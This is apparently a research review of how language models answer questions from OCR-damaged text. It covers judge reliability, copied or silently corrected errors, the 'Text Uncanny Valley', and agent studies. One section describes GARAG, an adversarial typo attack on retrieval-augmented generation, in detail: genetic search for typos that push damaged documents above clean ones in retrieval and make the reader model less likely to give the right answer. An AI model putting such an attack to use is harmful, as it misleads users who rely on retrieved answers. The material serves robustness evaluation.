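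Across 20 transcripts, the search found 1,049 failures, or 1,047 without duplicates. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2% of its questions, GPT-4.1 on 10.1% and GPT-4.1-mini on 15.3%. In a separate comparison on five transcripts, the adaptive search found failures in 7.1% of questions, compared with 2.9% when a program chose the kind of reasoning at random. Because the search looks for questions that cause failures, its failure rates don't estimate how often ordinary users would get a bad answer.

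The total also includes answers that were accurate but incomplete. The most common problem, at 27.3%, was turning a vague remark into a firm claim. Unsupported counts or claims of completeness made up 16.9%, and naming the wrong speaker made up 16.0%. Most of these look like misreadings of the transcript rather than answers from memory, so a judge's verdict that an answer is ungrounded doesn't show that the model relied on memory.

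Khairy and colleagues tested the judge by inserting one error into each of 239 good answers. It caught 93 of 95 changes of speaker but only 44 of 56 changed numbers. The changed numbers it missed typically differed from the original by a single digit, as do OCR errors such as "1814" for 1874.

### When the judge reads the damaged text

Noise also creates a problem for judges. A judge given the same damaged page as the reader model may accept "E1ias Thombury", because those exact characters are on the page, and reject the correct name, "Elias Thornbury", because it isn't. A model that repairs such errors would then score lower than one that copies them.

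The remedy in a test is to run the judge twice, once with the damaged page and once with the clean one.

| Verdict on damaged page | Verdict on clean page | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Not supported | Copied corruption | "E1ias Thombury" |
| Not supported | Supported | Repair or memory answer | "Elias Thornbury" |
| Supported | Supported | The answer was legible, or the judge repaired the text itself | "Elias Thornbury" |
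| Not supported | Not supported | Wrong correction or another error | "Elias Thompson" |

Swapping the answer in the document can then show whether the model produced a second-row answer by repairing the noisy text or by remembering it. The judge may also accept "Thombury" on the clean page as an obvious misspelling. A program should therefore compare the strings first for names, dates and amounts, and the judge should handle paraphrases and longer answers.

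FACTS Grounding excludes unreadable OCR text, so it can't show how often judges accept errors copied from such text. Qian and colleagues provide evidence that judges relying on OCR text reject correct claims. Their study tested whether judges could tell if a cited page supported a claim, using 928 claims about scanned documents, 318 of them fully supported.

| Checker and input | Correct verdicts | Supported claims accepted |
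|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, OCR text | 76.0% | 33.0% |
| MiniCheck, OCR text | 82.9% | 57.5% |
| HHEM, OCR text | 83.9% | 64.5% |
| AtomCite with Gemini 3.1 Pro, OCR text | 84.5% | 59.7% |
| AtomCite with Gemini 3.1 Pro, better OCR text | 87.7% | 69.8% |
| AtomCite with Gemini 3.1 Pro, OCR text and page image | 93.7% | 90.4% |

AlignScore, MiniCheck and HHEM are trained detectors. A judge that rejected every claim would be right 65.7% of the time, so the last column is more informative than the share of correct verdicts. With ordinary OCR text, Gemini rejected about 40% of the claims that the page supported. Adding the page image reduced this to under 10%, and judges using Claude and GPT models improved in the same way. Missing stamps, signatures and table cells contributed to the rejections, so misread letters do not explain all of them. The false claims cited the wrong page, had only partial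 support, or contained invented or altered facts. Copied OCR errors were not a separate category, so the results do not measure how often a judge would accept one, such as "E1ias Thombury".

Qian and colleagues also examined citation errors that models had made on their own. Judges that read only OCR text rejected 44% to 49% of the supported claims in this set, compared with 5% to 12% for judges that also saw the image. This comparison favours the image version, because nearly all 450 supported claims had been automatically labelled as errors and were included only after AtomCite, running on at least one of the three models, gave a different result. The constructed set in the table does not have this bias.

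The automatic labels had also reversed the ranking of the two judges. Before people checked the labels, the text-only judge appeared more accurate than the one with images, because many of its false alarms matched mistakes in them. An evaluator who builds labels from OCR text and then tests a judge on the same text could make a similar error.

In everyday use, the judge has no clean transcription to consult, but it may have a page image. When the text and image led to different verdicts, Qian and colleagues usually followed the image-based verdict, which was right in 77% to 87% of the cases they could settle. Rejecting an answer if either verdict was negative instead lowered Gemini's accuracy from 93.7% to 86.3%. Using images costs two to three times as much as checking OCR text with its layout preserved. Exact comparison is still necessary with an image, because a vision-language model may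 correct an odd spelling as it reads.

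## When the model ignores evidence that is there

A reader model can have the right page, with the answer legible on it, and still give a different answer. To study this failure, researchers have to damage the page without changing the answer span. They can't do this with whole pages of OCR output, because the errors can fall in the answer too. On receipts, for example, Anvari found that Qwen2.5 7B's F1 score for extracted values fell from 0.87 with clean transcriptions to between 0.15 and 0.49 with three OCR programs, but the OCR errors affected the values as well as the text around them.

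GARAG, the 2024 typo attack by Cho and colleagues, leaves the answer intact in the documents it alters. Its reader models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The experiment is still worth examining in detail because its headline figures suggest much more harm than the models' answers do.

### How GARAG finds harmful typos

GARAG (Genetic Attack on RAG) starts with a question, a document that a retriever found for it, and the reader model's correct answer. It adds typos to 20% of the document's tokens, but never to those in the answer. Each typo is one of four kinds: shuffled inner letters, letters cut from either end, a letter replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard, or a common human misspelling.

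The program makes 25 damaged versions of each document and improves them over as many as 25 rounds. In each round, it combines typos from pairs of versions, adds some new typos, undoes some old ones, and keeps the versions that do the most harm. It measures harm to the reader model by the GPR, where a value below 1 means that the correct answer has become less likely. For the retriever, it uses the relevance score ratio:

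RSR = exp(r(d, q)) / exp(r(d′, q))

Here r is the retriever's score for a document and a question, d is the clean document, and d′ is the damaged copy. A value below 1 means the damaged copy scores higher than the clean document and would displace it in the search results. An attack succeeds if both ratios are below 1.

Cho and colleagues drew their questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD. They mention a random sample of 1,000 but do not make clear whether that is the total or the number from each dataset. They used two retrievers, DPR and Contriever, and five reader models from 2023. The results below are percentages averaged over the three datasets. The last column is calculated from the others.

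| Reader and retriever | Damaged copy outranks clean one | Correct answer less likely | Both | Exact match | Containment | Successful attacks with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, DPR | 79.2 | 90.5 | 70.1 | 77.1 | 81.3 | 27 |
| Llama 2 13B, DPR | 78.4 | 92.0 | 70.8 | 81.9 | 87.3 | 18 |
| Vicuna 7B, DPR | 88.7 | 80.7 | 69.8 | 57.2 | 79.3 | 30 |
| Vicuna 13B, DPR | 88.8 | 81.6 | 70.8 | 58.4 | 83.2 | 24 |
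| Mistral 7B, DPR | 83.7 | 85.5 | 69.5 | 66.7 | 96.5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B, Contriever | 85.3 | 91.0 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 79.6 | 27 |
| Llama 2 13B, Contriever | 82.0 | 92.0 | 74.2 | 80.7 | 87.3 | 17 |
| Vicuna 7B, Contriever | 92.1 | 81.5 | 73.9 | 55.1 | 76.9 | 31 |
| Vicuna 13B, Contriever | 91.3 | 83.2 | 74.7 | 53.5 | 79.5 | 27 |
| Mistral 7B, Contriever | 89.2 | 86.6 | 75.9 | 63.1 | 95.3 | 6 |

Exact match and containment were both 100% before the attack. On average, exact match fell by about 33 points and containment by about 15, so more than half of the exact-match loss came from answers that still contained the right words. The Vicuna 13B averages with Contriever are less certain than the rest, because the paper's breakdown by dataset lists the same figures for that model as for Mistral, evidently by mistake.

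In one failure, Llama 2 7B was asked who sang the first line of the charity single "We Are the World". The noisy document lists seven singers for the first verse, all legibly, including Lionel Richie, Stevie Wonder and Tina Turner. Michael Jackson and Diana Ross come next. The model answered "Michael Jackson", although it had answered correctly from the clean document.

### What the GARAG scores measure

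The clean score is 100% because Cho and colleagues kept only questions that the reader model had answered correctly from the clean document. Damage to the document can therefore only lower the score.

Another of their experiments shows how fragile these correct answers were. They had GPT-3.5 reword the Natural Questions queries and gave Llama 2 7B the clean documents retrieved by Contriever. Rewording alone lowered exact match by 21 points, to 79.1%, compared with a 30-point drop, to 70.1%, from the search-selected typos alone. With both changes, exact match was 75.1%, only 4 points below the score for reworded questions and clean documents. Much of the typos' effect therefore depended on the exact question for which the program had selected them.

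The scoring of failed attacks, by contrast, makes the overall scores understate the harm done by successful ones. When an attack failed, meaning that either ratio was above 1, Cho and colleagues gave the reader model the clean document, which it could already answer from. Roughly a quarter to a third of the answers in the table therefore come from clean documents. In the last column, which corrects for this, Llama 2 7B gave a wrong answer after about 27% of successful attacks, compared with an overall containment loss of about 19 or 20 points.

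Even so, the attack success rates greatly overstate the number of wrong answers. With DPR, Mistral's rate of "grounding errors", which include any drop in the correct answer's probability, reached 85.5%, but 96.5% of its final answers still contained the correct answer. Excluding failed attacks, about 95% of Mistral's answers from damaged documents were right. Its exact match score fell to 66.7% largely because it added explanations to correct answers.

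The results also depend on the search picking typos that harm the reader model. When Cho and colleagues searched only for documents that fooled the retriever, just 18.0% of those documents made Llama 2 7B less likely to give the right answer, and exact match stayed at 94.4%. The documents had the same 20% typo rate, so that rate did not by itself cause widespread failure. This check used only one reader, one retriever and one dataset, but it is a better guide to typos that nobody has chosen for their effect.

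GPT-3.5 resisted the full attack better than the smaller models did. On Natural Questions, its exact match was 88.2% with DPR and 83.6% with Contriever, compared with 76.8% and 70.1% for Llama 2 7B.

Cho and colleagues also varied the share of damaged tokens from zero to 90% and found that light damage hurt the whole system most. They suggest that retrievers trained on clean text are more likely to reject badly damaged documents. The attack then fails and the reader model receives the clean document, which would explain why exact match recovers at high typo rates. The share of documents that made the correct answer less likely stayed high at every damage rate, so the recovery is not evidence that heavily damaged text is easier to read.

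### The Text Uncanny Valley

Tong and colleagues found that the newer models they tested did worst with moderately split words and partly recovered with fully split ones. They call this effect the Text Uncanny Valley, after the idea that people find almost-human robots more unsettling than obviously mechanical ones. Retrieval can't explain the effect, because no retriever was involved.

The main test used 100 contracts, 100 code changes from GitHub, and 100 long lists of school maths problems with solutions. At each of the eleven splitting rates, the model received a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and had to list the missing lines. In a second test, it had to find inserted lines. The score, micro-F1, penalises both missed lines and false alarms.

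The eight model variants included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, each with and without a "thinking" mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The others were Claude 4.5 Haiku, Grok-4.1-Fast, Qwen3-Plus and DeepSeek-V3. Only the GPT, Gemini and Claude models consistently produced the U-shaped curve. GPT-5.2 had the shallowest dip and Claude the deepest. Qwen's results were irregular, and DeepSeek almost stopped working on contracts when the text had a space between every letter.

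The effect was weaker for inserted lines. On code changes, all three models found nearly every inserted line at all rates. On the maths documents, Claude's score fell from about 0.95 to 0.75 and then recovered, while the other two models' scores changed little.

Tong and colleagues explain the curve with a two-regime hypothesis, in which the model works with familiar word tokens when few words are broken and with single characters when a space separates every letter. At intermediate rates, "Captain Thornbury" might become "Capt ain T hornbu ry", a mixture of fragments and single letters that suits neither way of processing text. They tested this hypothesis in several ways.

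| Change to the test | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three worked examples in the prompt | Gemini, on contracts | The curve kept its shape, and scores mostly did not improve |
| A space allowed only after each word's first letter | All three | The dip shrank on contracts and maths; scores rose steadily on code |
| Extra spaces or tabs between words | Not specified | No dip |
| Thinking mode | Gemini and GPT-5.2, on contracts | GPT-5.2 improved but still dipped; Gemini mostly did not improve |
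| One arithmetic problem at a time | All three | Gemini still dipped; GPT-5.2 and Claude stayed close to perfect |

The result for spaces between words shows that extra white space is harmless as long as the words stay whole. Tong and colleagues also conclude that irregular splitting matters more than the amount of splitting, but this is less clear because their regular version adds far fewer spaces. In the harbour sentence, a space after the first letter of every word fills only 10 of the 41 available gaps, or 24%. A fairer comparison would use equal numbers of regular and irregular spaces.

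They also measured how varied the tokens were at each rate, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

p(t) is the share of the document's tokens that are token t. Entropy rose and then fell, peaking at a lower rate than the one where the models scored worst. If a mixture of tokens directly caused the errors, both should occur at the same rate. Tong and colleagues suggest that word-level processing breaks down before character-level processing becomes effective. But they calculated entropy with GPT-4's tokenizer, and the peak might be elsewhere with a different one. They describe this evidence as indirect because they could not examine the models' internal states.

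The task may explain part of the dip. A missing line counts as found only if the model's version matches it exactly, ignoring capitalization. The worked examples keep the irregular spaces in their answers, so a model might identify the right line but be marked wrong for tidying the spacing. Tong and colleagues state that most of the drop reflects real detection failures. But irregular spacing is harder to reproduce than a space after every letter, and the dip disappeared for two of the three models when the answer was a single number.

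Tong and colleagues list question answering as untested, so we can only infer whether the valley appears there. Naming the captain who surveyed a harbour needs only a short answer, as arithmetic does, so GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku would probably cope well with a short page of split words. The arithmetic problems gave the models very little text to search, however, so a long document could still cause trouble.

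### Broken tokens

A model might miss an intact answer for at least four plausible reasons. The damage may break the surrounding words into unfamiliar tokens, hide the words that link the answer to the question, make a nearby name look like a better answer, or lead the model to answer from memory. More than one of these can contribute to the same mistake.

The most detailed evidence on broken tokens comes from research on models' internals. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) asked models for the word that matches a definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They started with definitions that each model could answer and inserted a random letter or digit into the most important words, turning "young" into "youneg". With one typo, accuracy was 86% for Gemma 2 2B, 93% for 9B and 95% for 27B.

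A typo changes both the letters and the number of tokens. To separate these effects, Tsuji and colleagues also split correctly spelled words into the same number of tokens. They then scored each neuron, a small unit within the model, by how much more strongly it responded to typos than to either control:

Δ = activation with typos − max(activation with clean text, activation with split text)

Tsuji and colleagues called the top 0.5% of neurons "typo neurons" and switched them off. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on text with typos fell from 86% to 73%, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. But accuracy on clean text also fell, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons aren't used only for typos. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't show whether a neuron helps to repair typos or merely reacts to them.

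They did the same with attention heads, the parts of a model that combine information from different positions in the text. The heads that responded most distinctively to typos spread their attention more widely across the text. Switching them off hurt the smallest Gemma model more than switching off random heads did, but in the two larger models, switching off random heads did more harm. These results only weakly support the idea that specialised heads repair typos.

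Yang and colleagues split multiple-choice questions into single characters, which removed almost every familiar token. Gemma 2 9B lost only 3.5 to 7.8 percentage points of accuracy and Qwen2.5 7B lost 2.3 to 9.1, while Llama 3.2 3B lost 31 to 36. Gemma and Qwen still answered most questions, so broken tokens alone would not explain a large failure by either model on a lightly damaged page.

The early layers seem to matter most for reassembling words. When Yang and colleagues prevented the letters of a word from attending to one another in those layers, the models recovered fewer words and answered less accurately. But the total number of recovered words predicts accuracy poorly. At the models' best layers, more of the original tokens were recoverable in Llama than in Qwen, yet Llama's accuracy fell much more. In Llama, most of the words became recoverable only in later layers, where removing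 them no longer affected the answers.

Real damage also changes letters, and reassembly alone can't repair them. Tsuji and colleagues' results suggest that models make such repairs using distant context as well as nearby letters, and a damaged page provides less reliable context.

### Lost links and competing names

In the harbour sentence, "surveyed" and "1874" connect the name "Elias Thornbury" to the event in the question. If typos obscure those two terms, the name is still legible, but the model may no longer recognize it as the answer.

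In the "We Are the World" passage, the song "pens with" the first group of singers. The original presumably had "opens with", so the typo left a real word with the wrong meaning. In the next sentence, Jackson and Ross "f0llow" instead of "follow". Both words helped to establish who sang first, but the phrase "singing the first verse" is intact, so a careful person could still answer correctly.

In some examples, the model's wrong answer also appeared in the document. Asked when Michael Jordan won his last championship, Mistral answered 2002 instead of 1998. The document mentioned his "fianl championship" and 1998, but later described another team's three titles from 2000 to 2002. Another question asked which site of an enzyme is called the allosteric site. The document distinguished the "regulatory site", which was the correct answer, from the "active site", which Llama 2 7B chose.

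Cho and colleagues print six wrong answers, four of which appear elsewhere in the document. The researchers chose these examples, so the counts can't show how common each kind of error is. An evaluator who finds a wrong answer elsewhere in the document should also record its position, because a rival name in the next sentence is a more likely source of the error than one in a footnote.

Some of the documents are poor tests of reading even before they are damaged. When asked for the third-largest US state, Vicuna 7B changed its answer to Oregon after the passage was damaged. The accepted answers were California and Alaska, but the passage was about the western states' populations and mentioned California without ranking it. The model probably got its original answer from memory, so the change to Oregon doesn't show that it ignored evidence. Checking that the clean passage supports the accepted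 answer would have removed this question.

Cho and colleagues repeated the attack by adding punctuation before or after words instead of changing their letters. With Llama 2 7B and Contriever on Natural Questions, exact match was 68.9%, slightly lower than the 70.1% for ordinary typos. Neither the broken-token nor the lost-link explanation fits this result well, because punctuation after a word often leaves the word's own token unchanged, and every linking word was still correctly spelled. The search may have found small edits that changed an already uncertain answer.

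### Falling back on memory

Michael Jackson helped write "We Are the World", so the model could have connected him with the song from its training alone. If a damaged page seems less reliable, the model might give more weight to such associations. Research on knowledge conflicts, in which a document contradicts what a model learned in training, offers some indirect evidence for this.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two earlier findings. When researchers swapped a new name into an existing passage, a model kept its remembered answer 47% of the time. When the passage was a fluent argument for a false answer, models followed the passage 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. If that is right, models should answer from memory more often when damage makes a passage less coherent. Neither finding tests this directly,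 because the passages differed in how well they supported their answers, not in how many typos they contained.

Models can also rely too heavily on a document. The same paper cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2 had to answer questions from memory. Its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible but conflicting information. So a general tendency to favor memory over documents probably doesn't explain that model's errors, although it might still favor memory when a passage looks garbled.

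Models also resist a document's answer more when the fact is changeable or disputed, according to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026). These traits predicted resistance more consistently than how well known the fact was. A model might therefore answer from memory more often when reading a damaged page about a city's current mayor than one about an 1874 survey, and a test should include questions about both kinds of fact.

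Looking for attention heads that favour memory may not settle the matter. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes research in which heads that promoted the document's answer and heads that promoted the remembered one switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. A head identified on clean pages may therefore not have the same role on damaged ones.

### Telling the explanations apart

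The four explanations predict different results when an evaluator changes one part of a page on which the model fails. Suppose a page says Captain Elias Thornbury surveyed the harbour in 1874 and Captain Robert Marsh surveyed it again in 1881. Asked who surveyed it in 1874, a model answers correctly from the clean page but answers "Robert Marsh" when the page contains typos outside both names.

| Explanation | Change | Result that would support it |
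|---|---|---|
| Broken tokens | Restore every letter, but force the tokenizer to keep splitting the words into small pieces | The model still answers "Robert Marsh" |
| Lost links | Restore only "surveyed" and the dates | The right answer returns, but not when the evaluator restores an equal number of other words |
| Competing name | Replace "Robert Marsh" with "Henry Doyle" on the page | The model now answers "Henry Doyle" |
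| Memory | Ask without the page, then make the same replacement | The model answers "Robert Marsh" both times |

The first test requires an open model, because commercial services don't usually let users choose how the tokenizer splits a word. The other three work with any model, though the memory test again requires sampling several answers without showing the model the page.

No single change will reveal a cause that works only in combination with another. A damaged link may do little harm when Thornbury is the only captain on the page, but a great deal when Marsh is there too. To find out, the evaluator can vary both conditions on many pages, keeping the number of typos and the increase in tokens equal. These are invented error rates:

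| | Typos in unrelated words | Typos in linking words |
|---|---|---|
| No competing name | 4% | 7% |
| Competing name present | 6% | 30% |

Damage to the linking words raises the error rate by 3 percentage points when there is no competing name and by 24 points when there is one. The 21-point difference is the interaction between the two causes. Removing the competing names to simplify the pages would have hidden most of the problem.

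The same design would show whether the findings from 2023 models apply to newer ones. GARAG shows that typos can make those older models miss answers that are still legible, but because it searches for typos that cause failures, its failure rate can't be used as an estimate for ordinary documents. Tong and colleagues tested much stronger models but didn't ask them questions about the content of a damaged page. A direct comparison would ask the same questions about clean pages and about copies with randomly placed typos that leave the answers intact.

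### Overlooking evidence in undamaged text

A recent model can overlook information even when the document is undamaged. In one example in *TimeStampEval* (2025), GPT-5 had to return the last three sentences of a speaker's passage. It completed more than 90% of such tasks, but sometimes joined sentences that weren't adjacent in the transcript.

In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing a series of commands. They examined 30 GPT-5-mini failures from ALFWorld, a benchmark that describes household tasks in text, and 30 from AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as email and shopping. They concluded that the agent had overlooked information already in its context in 20 of the ALFWorld failures and 10 of the AppWorld failures. In another 8 ALFWorld failures and 11 AppWorld failures, it had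 never obtained the information it needed.

The ALFWorld figure is probably too high as an estimate of ignored evidence. A program counted a failure as "overlooked" if the agent had seen enough of the required objects but had not picked one up, cleaned or heated it as instructed, or put it in the right place. An agent could fail in these ways because of poor planning, even if it had used everything it had read. For AppWorld, Claude Opus 4.6 read the full record of each attempt and chose the main cause, with "read but overlooked" as a separate category. This category is closer to ignored evidence, but the result relies on one model's judgement of 30 cases.

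Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents tend to overlook information that appeared many steps earlier or was buried among irrelevant fields in a long response. A reader model searching a long OCR page faces similar conditions. Typos would make the search harder, and an evaluator without a clean version of the page might blame the typos for the whole failure.

The ACCORD system adds a second model that checks each action before it changes anything. In AppWorld, this model reviews the earlier steps, looks up missing facts, and either approves the action or sends the relevant evidence back to the agent. On the harder AppWorld tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate rose from 42.0% to 62.6% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 73.4% to 84.2%. On ALFWorld, where the second model only summarises the current state, GPT-5-mini completed 85 of 109 tasks, up from 77.

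The timing of the information seems to matter. On the easier AppWorld tasks, telling GPT-5-mini to explore the apps before starting lowered its success rate from 63.7% to 61.9%. Telling it to inspect content instead of guessing raised the rate to 69.6%, both instructions together raised it to 72.0%, and the full system reached 78.0%. Some of that gain came from finding new facts rather than using old ones, so it doesn't measure how often the agent had ignored evidence. A cleaner test would let the second model repeat only what was already in the context.

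## When the model copies corrupted text or corrects it silently

MultiOCR-QA gives an example in which a model copied a scanning error in a mayor's title, answering "Hrn. Bürgermeistet Mousson". Piryani and colleagues don't say which model wrote this. They present the answer as an illustration, so it shows that models copy such errors but not how often.

### Six models on old texts

MultiOCR-QA has about 60,000 questions: 10,875 in English, 10,004 in French and 39,200 in German. Most of the passages come from a 2019 competition on correcting OCR output, which supplied both the raw OCR text and a corrected version. Piryani and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B pick short phrases from the corrected text and write a question for each, so every reference answer uses the corrected spelling.

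They then asked six open models from 2024 the same questions about each version. These are the French results, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Containment, corrected text | Containment, raw OCR | BERTScore, corrected text | BERTScore, raw OCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.8 | 43.0 | 73.1 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.4 | 41.3 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.6 | 42.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
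| Mixtral | 48.3 | 39.0 | 68.7 | 67.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.0 | 43.2 | 72.5 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.6 | 46.1 | 73.3 | 72.0 |

Every model's containment fell by 9 to 12 points, but BERTScore barely changed. The larger Qwen model lost almost as much containment as the smaller one, so size helped little.

Copying corrupted text would lower containment much more than BERTScore, because one misspelled name fails the containment check but changes few of an answer's tokens. For Qwen2.5 7B, containment fell by 11.8 points and BERTScore by 1.1. If the BERTScore drop came only from the answers that account for the containment drop, those answers lost about 9 points each on average, which is consistent with one misspelled name in a sentence.

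A small drop in BERTScore could also occur if the answers contained the wrong name. The German results show how little BERTScore reacts to any kind of error. Qwen2.5 7B's containment fell by two thirds, from 15.9 to 5.3, while its BERTScore fell only from 62.8 to 59.5. The French losses could therefore include wrong corrections, names from elsewhere in the passage, and phrases missing entirely from the OCR output. Piryani and colleagues did not search the answers for the damaged strings. Anyone with the models' answers could do so, because the dataset contains both versions of each passage.

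The German scores are of little use for anything else. Native speakers rated 100 questions in each language on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the German reference answers 1.59 for correctness, compared with 3.30 for French and 3.75 for English. Piryani and colleagues attribute the low German score to the many errors that remain in the "corrected" German text. When the reference answer is wrong or garbled, we can learn little about the model from a failed match.

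The measured English losses are smaller, at 8% to 15% of the containment score, but GPT-3.5 corrected the text for 10,000 of the English questions, which come from American newspapers. If GPT-3.5 left errors in place, the noisy and corrected versions differ less than they should, and if it guessed wrongly, the reference contains a silent correction. On 513 English questions with hand-corrected text, Gemma 2 27B's containment score fell from 58.1 to 46.2, a loss of 20%, compared with under 8% on the full English set. The passages in the two sets also differ in other ways, but the smaller set is more trustworthy.

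### What the OCR software had already lost

Anvari's tests on 100 receipts from the CORD collection show a much steeper fall. Qwen2.5 7B had to list each label on a receipt with its value. Value F1 is the token F1 of each value, or zero when the model misses the label.

| Text given to the model | CER of the text | Share of labels found | Value F1 | Value F1 ÷ labels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
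| Clean transcription | – | 0.905 | 0.875 | 0.97 |
| PaddleOCR | 48% | 0.693 | 0.491 | 0.71 |
| EasyOCR | 50% | 0.518 | 0.277 | 0.54 |
| Tesseract | 80% | 0.273 | 0.149 | 0.54 |

The last column estimates how good the values were under the labels the model found. It is approximate because it divides one average by another. From EasyOCR to Tesseract, the overall score nearly halves while this column stays the same, so the additional loss comes from missing labels. With PaddleOCR, missing labels and wrong values contribute about equally. The error rates count reordered text as an error, so they overstate the number of misread letters.

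A wrong value can still have several causes. Anvari gives examples from Qwen2.5 7B with PaddleOCR text:

| Clean text | OCR text | What the model returned |
|---|---|---|
| "OLIVE9 PHARMACY" | "YLIVE9 PHARMACY" | The damaged name |
| "GOOD BROKEN LEAKED" | "ODDEROKEN IZAFED" | The damaged string |
| "TA #: T07281A" | The number without its label | Nothing for this field |
| Prices beside their items | Prices moved to neighbouring lines | Wrong prices for three items |

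In the first two cases, the model copied corrupted text. It reported "ODDEROKEN IZAFED" as the condition of a shipment, even though that is not a plausible phrase. In the third case, the software had dropped the label that gave the number its meaning. In the fourth, the software had scrambled the layout, so the model could copy every digit correctly and still be wrong. Anvari chose these cases by inspection and did not count how often each kind occurred.

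Another collection, SROIE, comes closer to isolating damaged values. Its receipts have four fields (company, date, address and total), and the prompt names all four. With PaddleOCR text, Qwen2.5 7B still returned 99% of the labels, but the share of exactly correct values fell from 69% to 57%. The label score is high mostly because the model filled in the fields named in the prompt. The drop in correct values is consistent with copying, but the errors also include the misread date that became "7/02/2018", which is a wrong correction.

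To separate these causes, an evaluator can sort the fields by what the OCR text contains before looking at the model's answers. Suppose that 50 of 100 values are intact, 30 are damaged and 20 are missing. The model gets 45 of the intact values right. Of the damaged ones, it copies 24, repairs 2 and gets 4 wrong in other ways. It gets none of the missing ones. Its score is 47%, and the 53 failures are 24 copies, 20 values missing from the OCR text, 5 intact values that the model missed, and 4 other errors. The overall score doesn't show that the model copied 24 of the 30 damaged values, a copied-corruption rate of 80%.

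### How a model copies a string it has never seen

Most language models are transformers, and some of their attention heads, called induction heads, are good at continuing repeated text. If "Thombury" reaches the model as the tokens "Th", "omb" and "ury", then once the model has written "Th" in its answer, an induction head finds the earlier "Th" on the page and raises the score of the token that followed it, "omb". This works for any string, whether or not it is a word.

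The model's knowledge of names pulls the other way and raises the score of "orn". In a simplified picture, the two influences add to the scores of their tokens, and the odds depend on the difference:

odds of "omb" over "orn" = exp(copying boost − language boost)

If copying adds 3 to the logit for "omb" and language knowledge adds 2 to the logit for "orn", the odds favor "omb" by about 2.7 to 1, and the model writes it 73% of the time. If the language boost rises to 4, the odds reverse, and the model writes "orn" 73% of the time. Because the model makes a separate choice at each token, it can repair "E1ias" and then copy "Thombury".

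If the correct spelling appears elsewhere in the prompt, the model should be less likely to copy the damaged one, because the heads then have two possible continuations to copy. The Mousson answer fits this account, since the question spelled the delegation's name correctly but did not contain the correct spelling of the mayor's title. However, the delegation's name might just have been easier for the model to repair. A direct test would be to switch off the copying heads in an open model and count how many "Thombury" answers disappear.

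Prompts can also make a model more likely to copy corrupted text. Developers often tell a reader model to use the document's own words and add nothing, to stop it from answering from memory. Anvari's prompt, for example, discouraged fields that the receipt did not support. A model that strictly follows an instruction to use only the document's words has to write "Thombury", because "Thornbury" does not appear on the damaged page. An evaluator can measure the effect by using the same damaged pages to ask for the surveyor's name, for the exact words that give it, and for the name the writer intended. If the copied-corruption rate barely changes between these requests, the instruction is not the main cause.

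Direct evidence that models can reproduce meaningless strings comes from models that read images. Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each page and asked Qwen3-VL 4B to read it. The model reproduced 96% of ordinary words exactly, and 76% of words made of random letters. It never answered with the original word that a random string had replaced.

### When the odd spelling is the right answer

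Lee and colleagues built FaithC4 to study an error in which a model corrects text that it should have transcribed exactly. It contains 1,455 single pages of web text in English, Chinese and Korean. They changed about 5% of the characters on each page in one of three ways: shuffling the inner letters of a word ("standard" to "sdanartd"), replacing letters with similar-looking ones, or replacing them with random letters. They printed the altered text clearly on a page image and asked 15 systems to transcribe it.

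The table shows some of the results for shuffled English words. The fourth column multiplies the two before it, so it is an estimate.

| System | Altered words misread | Misreadings that restored the original word | Altered words restored | Unaltered words misread, clean page → altered page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.7% | 0% | 0% | 0.40% → 0.57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0% | 0.35% → 0.41% |
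| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.4% | 24% | 0.8% | 0.73% → 2.45% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 4.0% | 31% | 1.2% | 0.40% → 2.93% |
| olmOCR 2 7B | 4.8% | 59% | 2.8% | 0.42% → 3.76% |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 10.4% | 46% | 4.8% | 1.34% → 7.89% |

The percentages in the third column must be shares of the misreadings, although Lee and colleagues describe them as shares of all altered words. Their description would make restoration very common, but no system misread more than 10.4% of the shuffled words. On full pages, these models restored at most about one altered word in twenty, and most restored far fewer.

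The comparison with random letters is better evidence that knowledge of language causes the restorations. Qwen3-VL 4B misread 4.0% of shuffled words, which still resemble real words, but only 1.8% of random strings. Tesseract, which relies much less on knowledge of likely words, misread about 0.7% of both.

Most of the additional errors were on unaltered words. An average English page has 599 words, of which about 44 were shuffled. Qwen3-VL 4B misread about 2 of those 44, but made roughly 14 more errors than usual on the other 555. A question-answering system that starts from page images may therefore misread a legible answer because of damage elsewhere on the page.

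A general-purpose model can avoid the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did about as well as Tesseract on altered English pages, although Lee and colleagues excluded 44 of its 500 English documents because it failed on at least one version of each.

Qwen3-VL 4B restored words more often when asked for a single word. In the highlighting test, it restored 4.9% of shuffled words and 6.0% of words with look-alike letters, compared with an estimated 1.2% of shuffled words in full transcriptions. Asking for one word is closer to ordinary question answering, so transcription tests may understate how often a model corrects the names it gives as answers.

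In the shuffled group, the model restored only words of four to seven letters and none of the 138 longer ones. Lee and colleagues call this a sharp cutoff, but the model restored only 20 words in total. Shuffling also damages a long word much more than a typical OCR error does. "Thombury" keeps most of the letters of "Thornbury" in order, so its length would probably not stop the model from correcting it.

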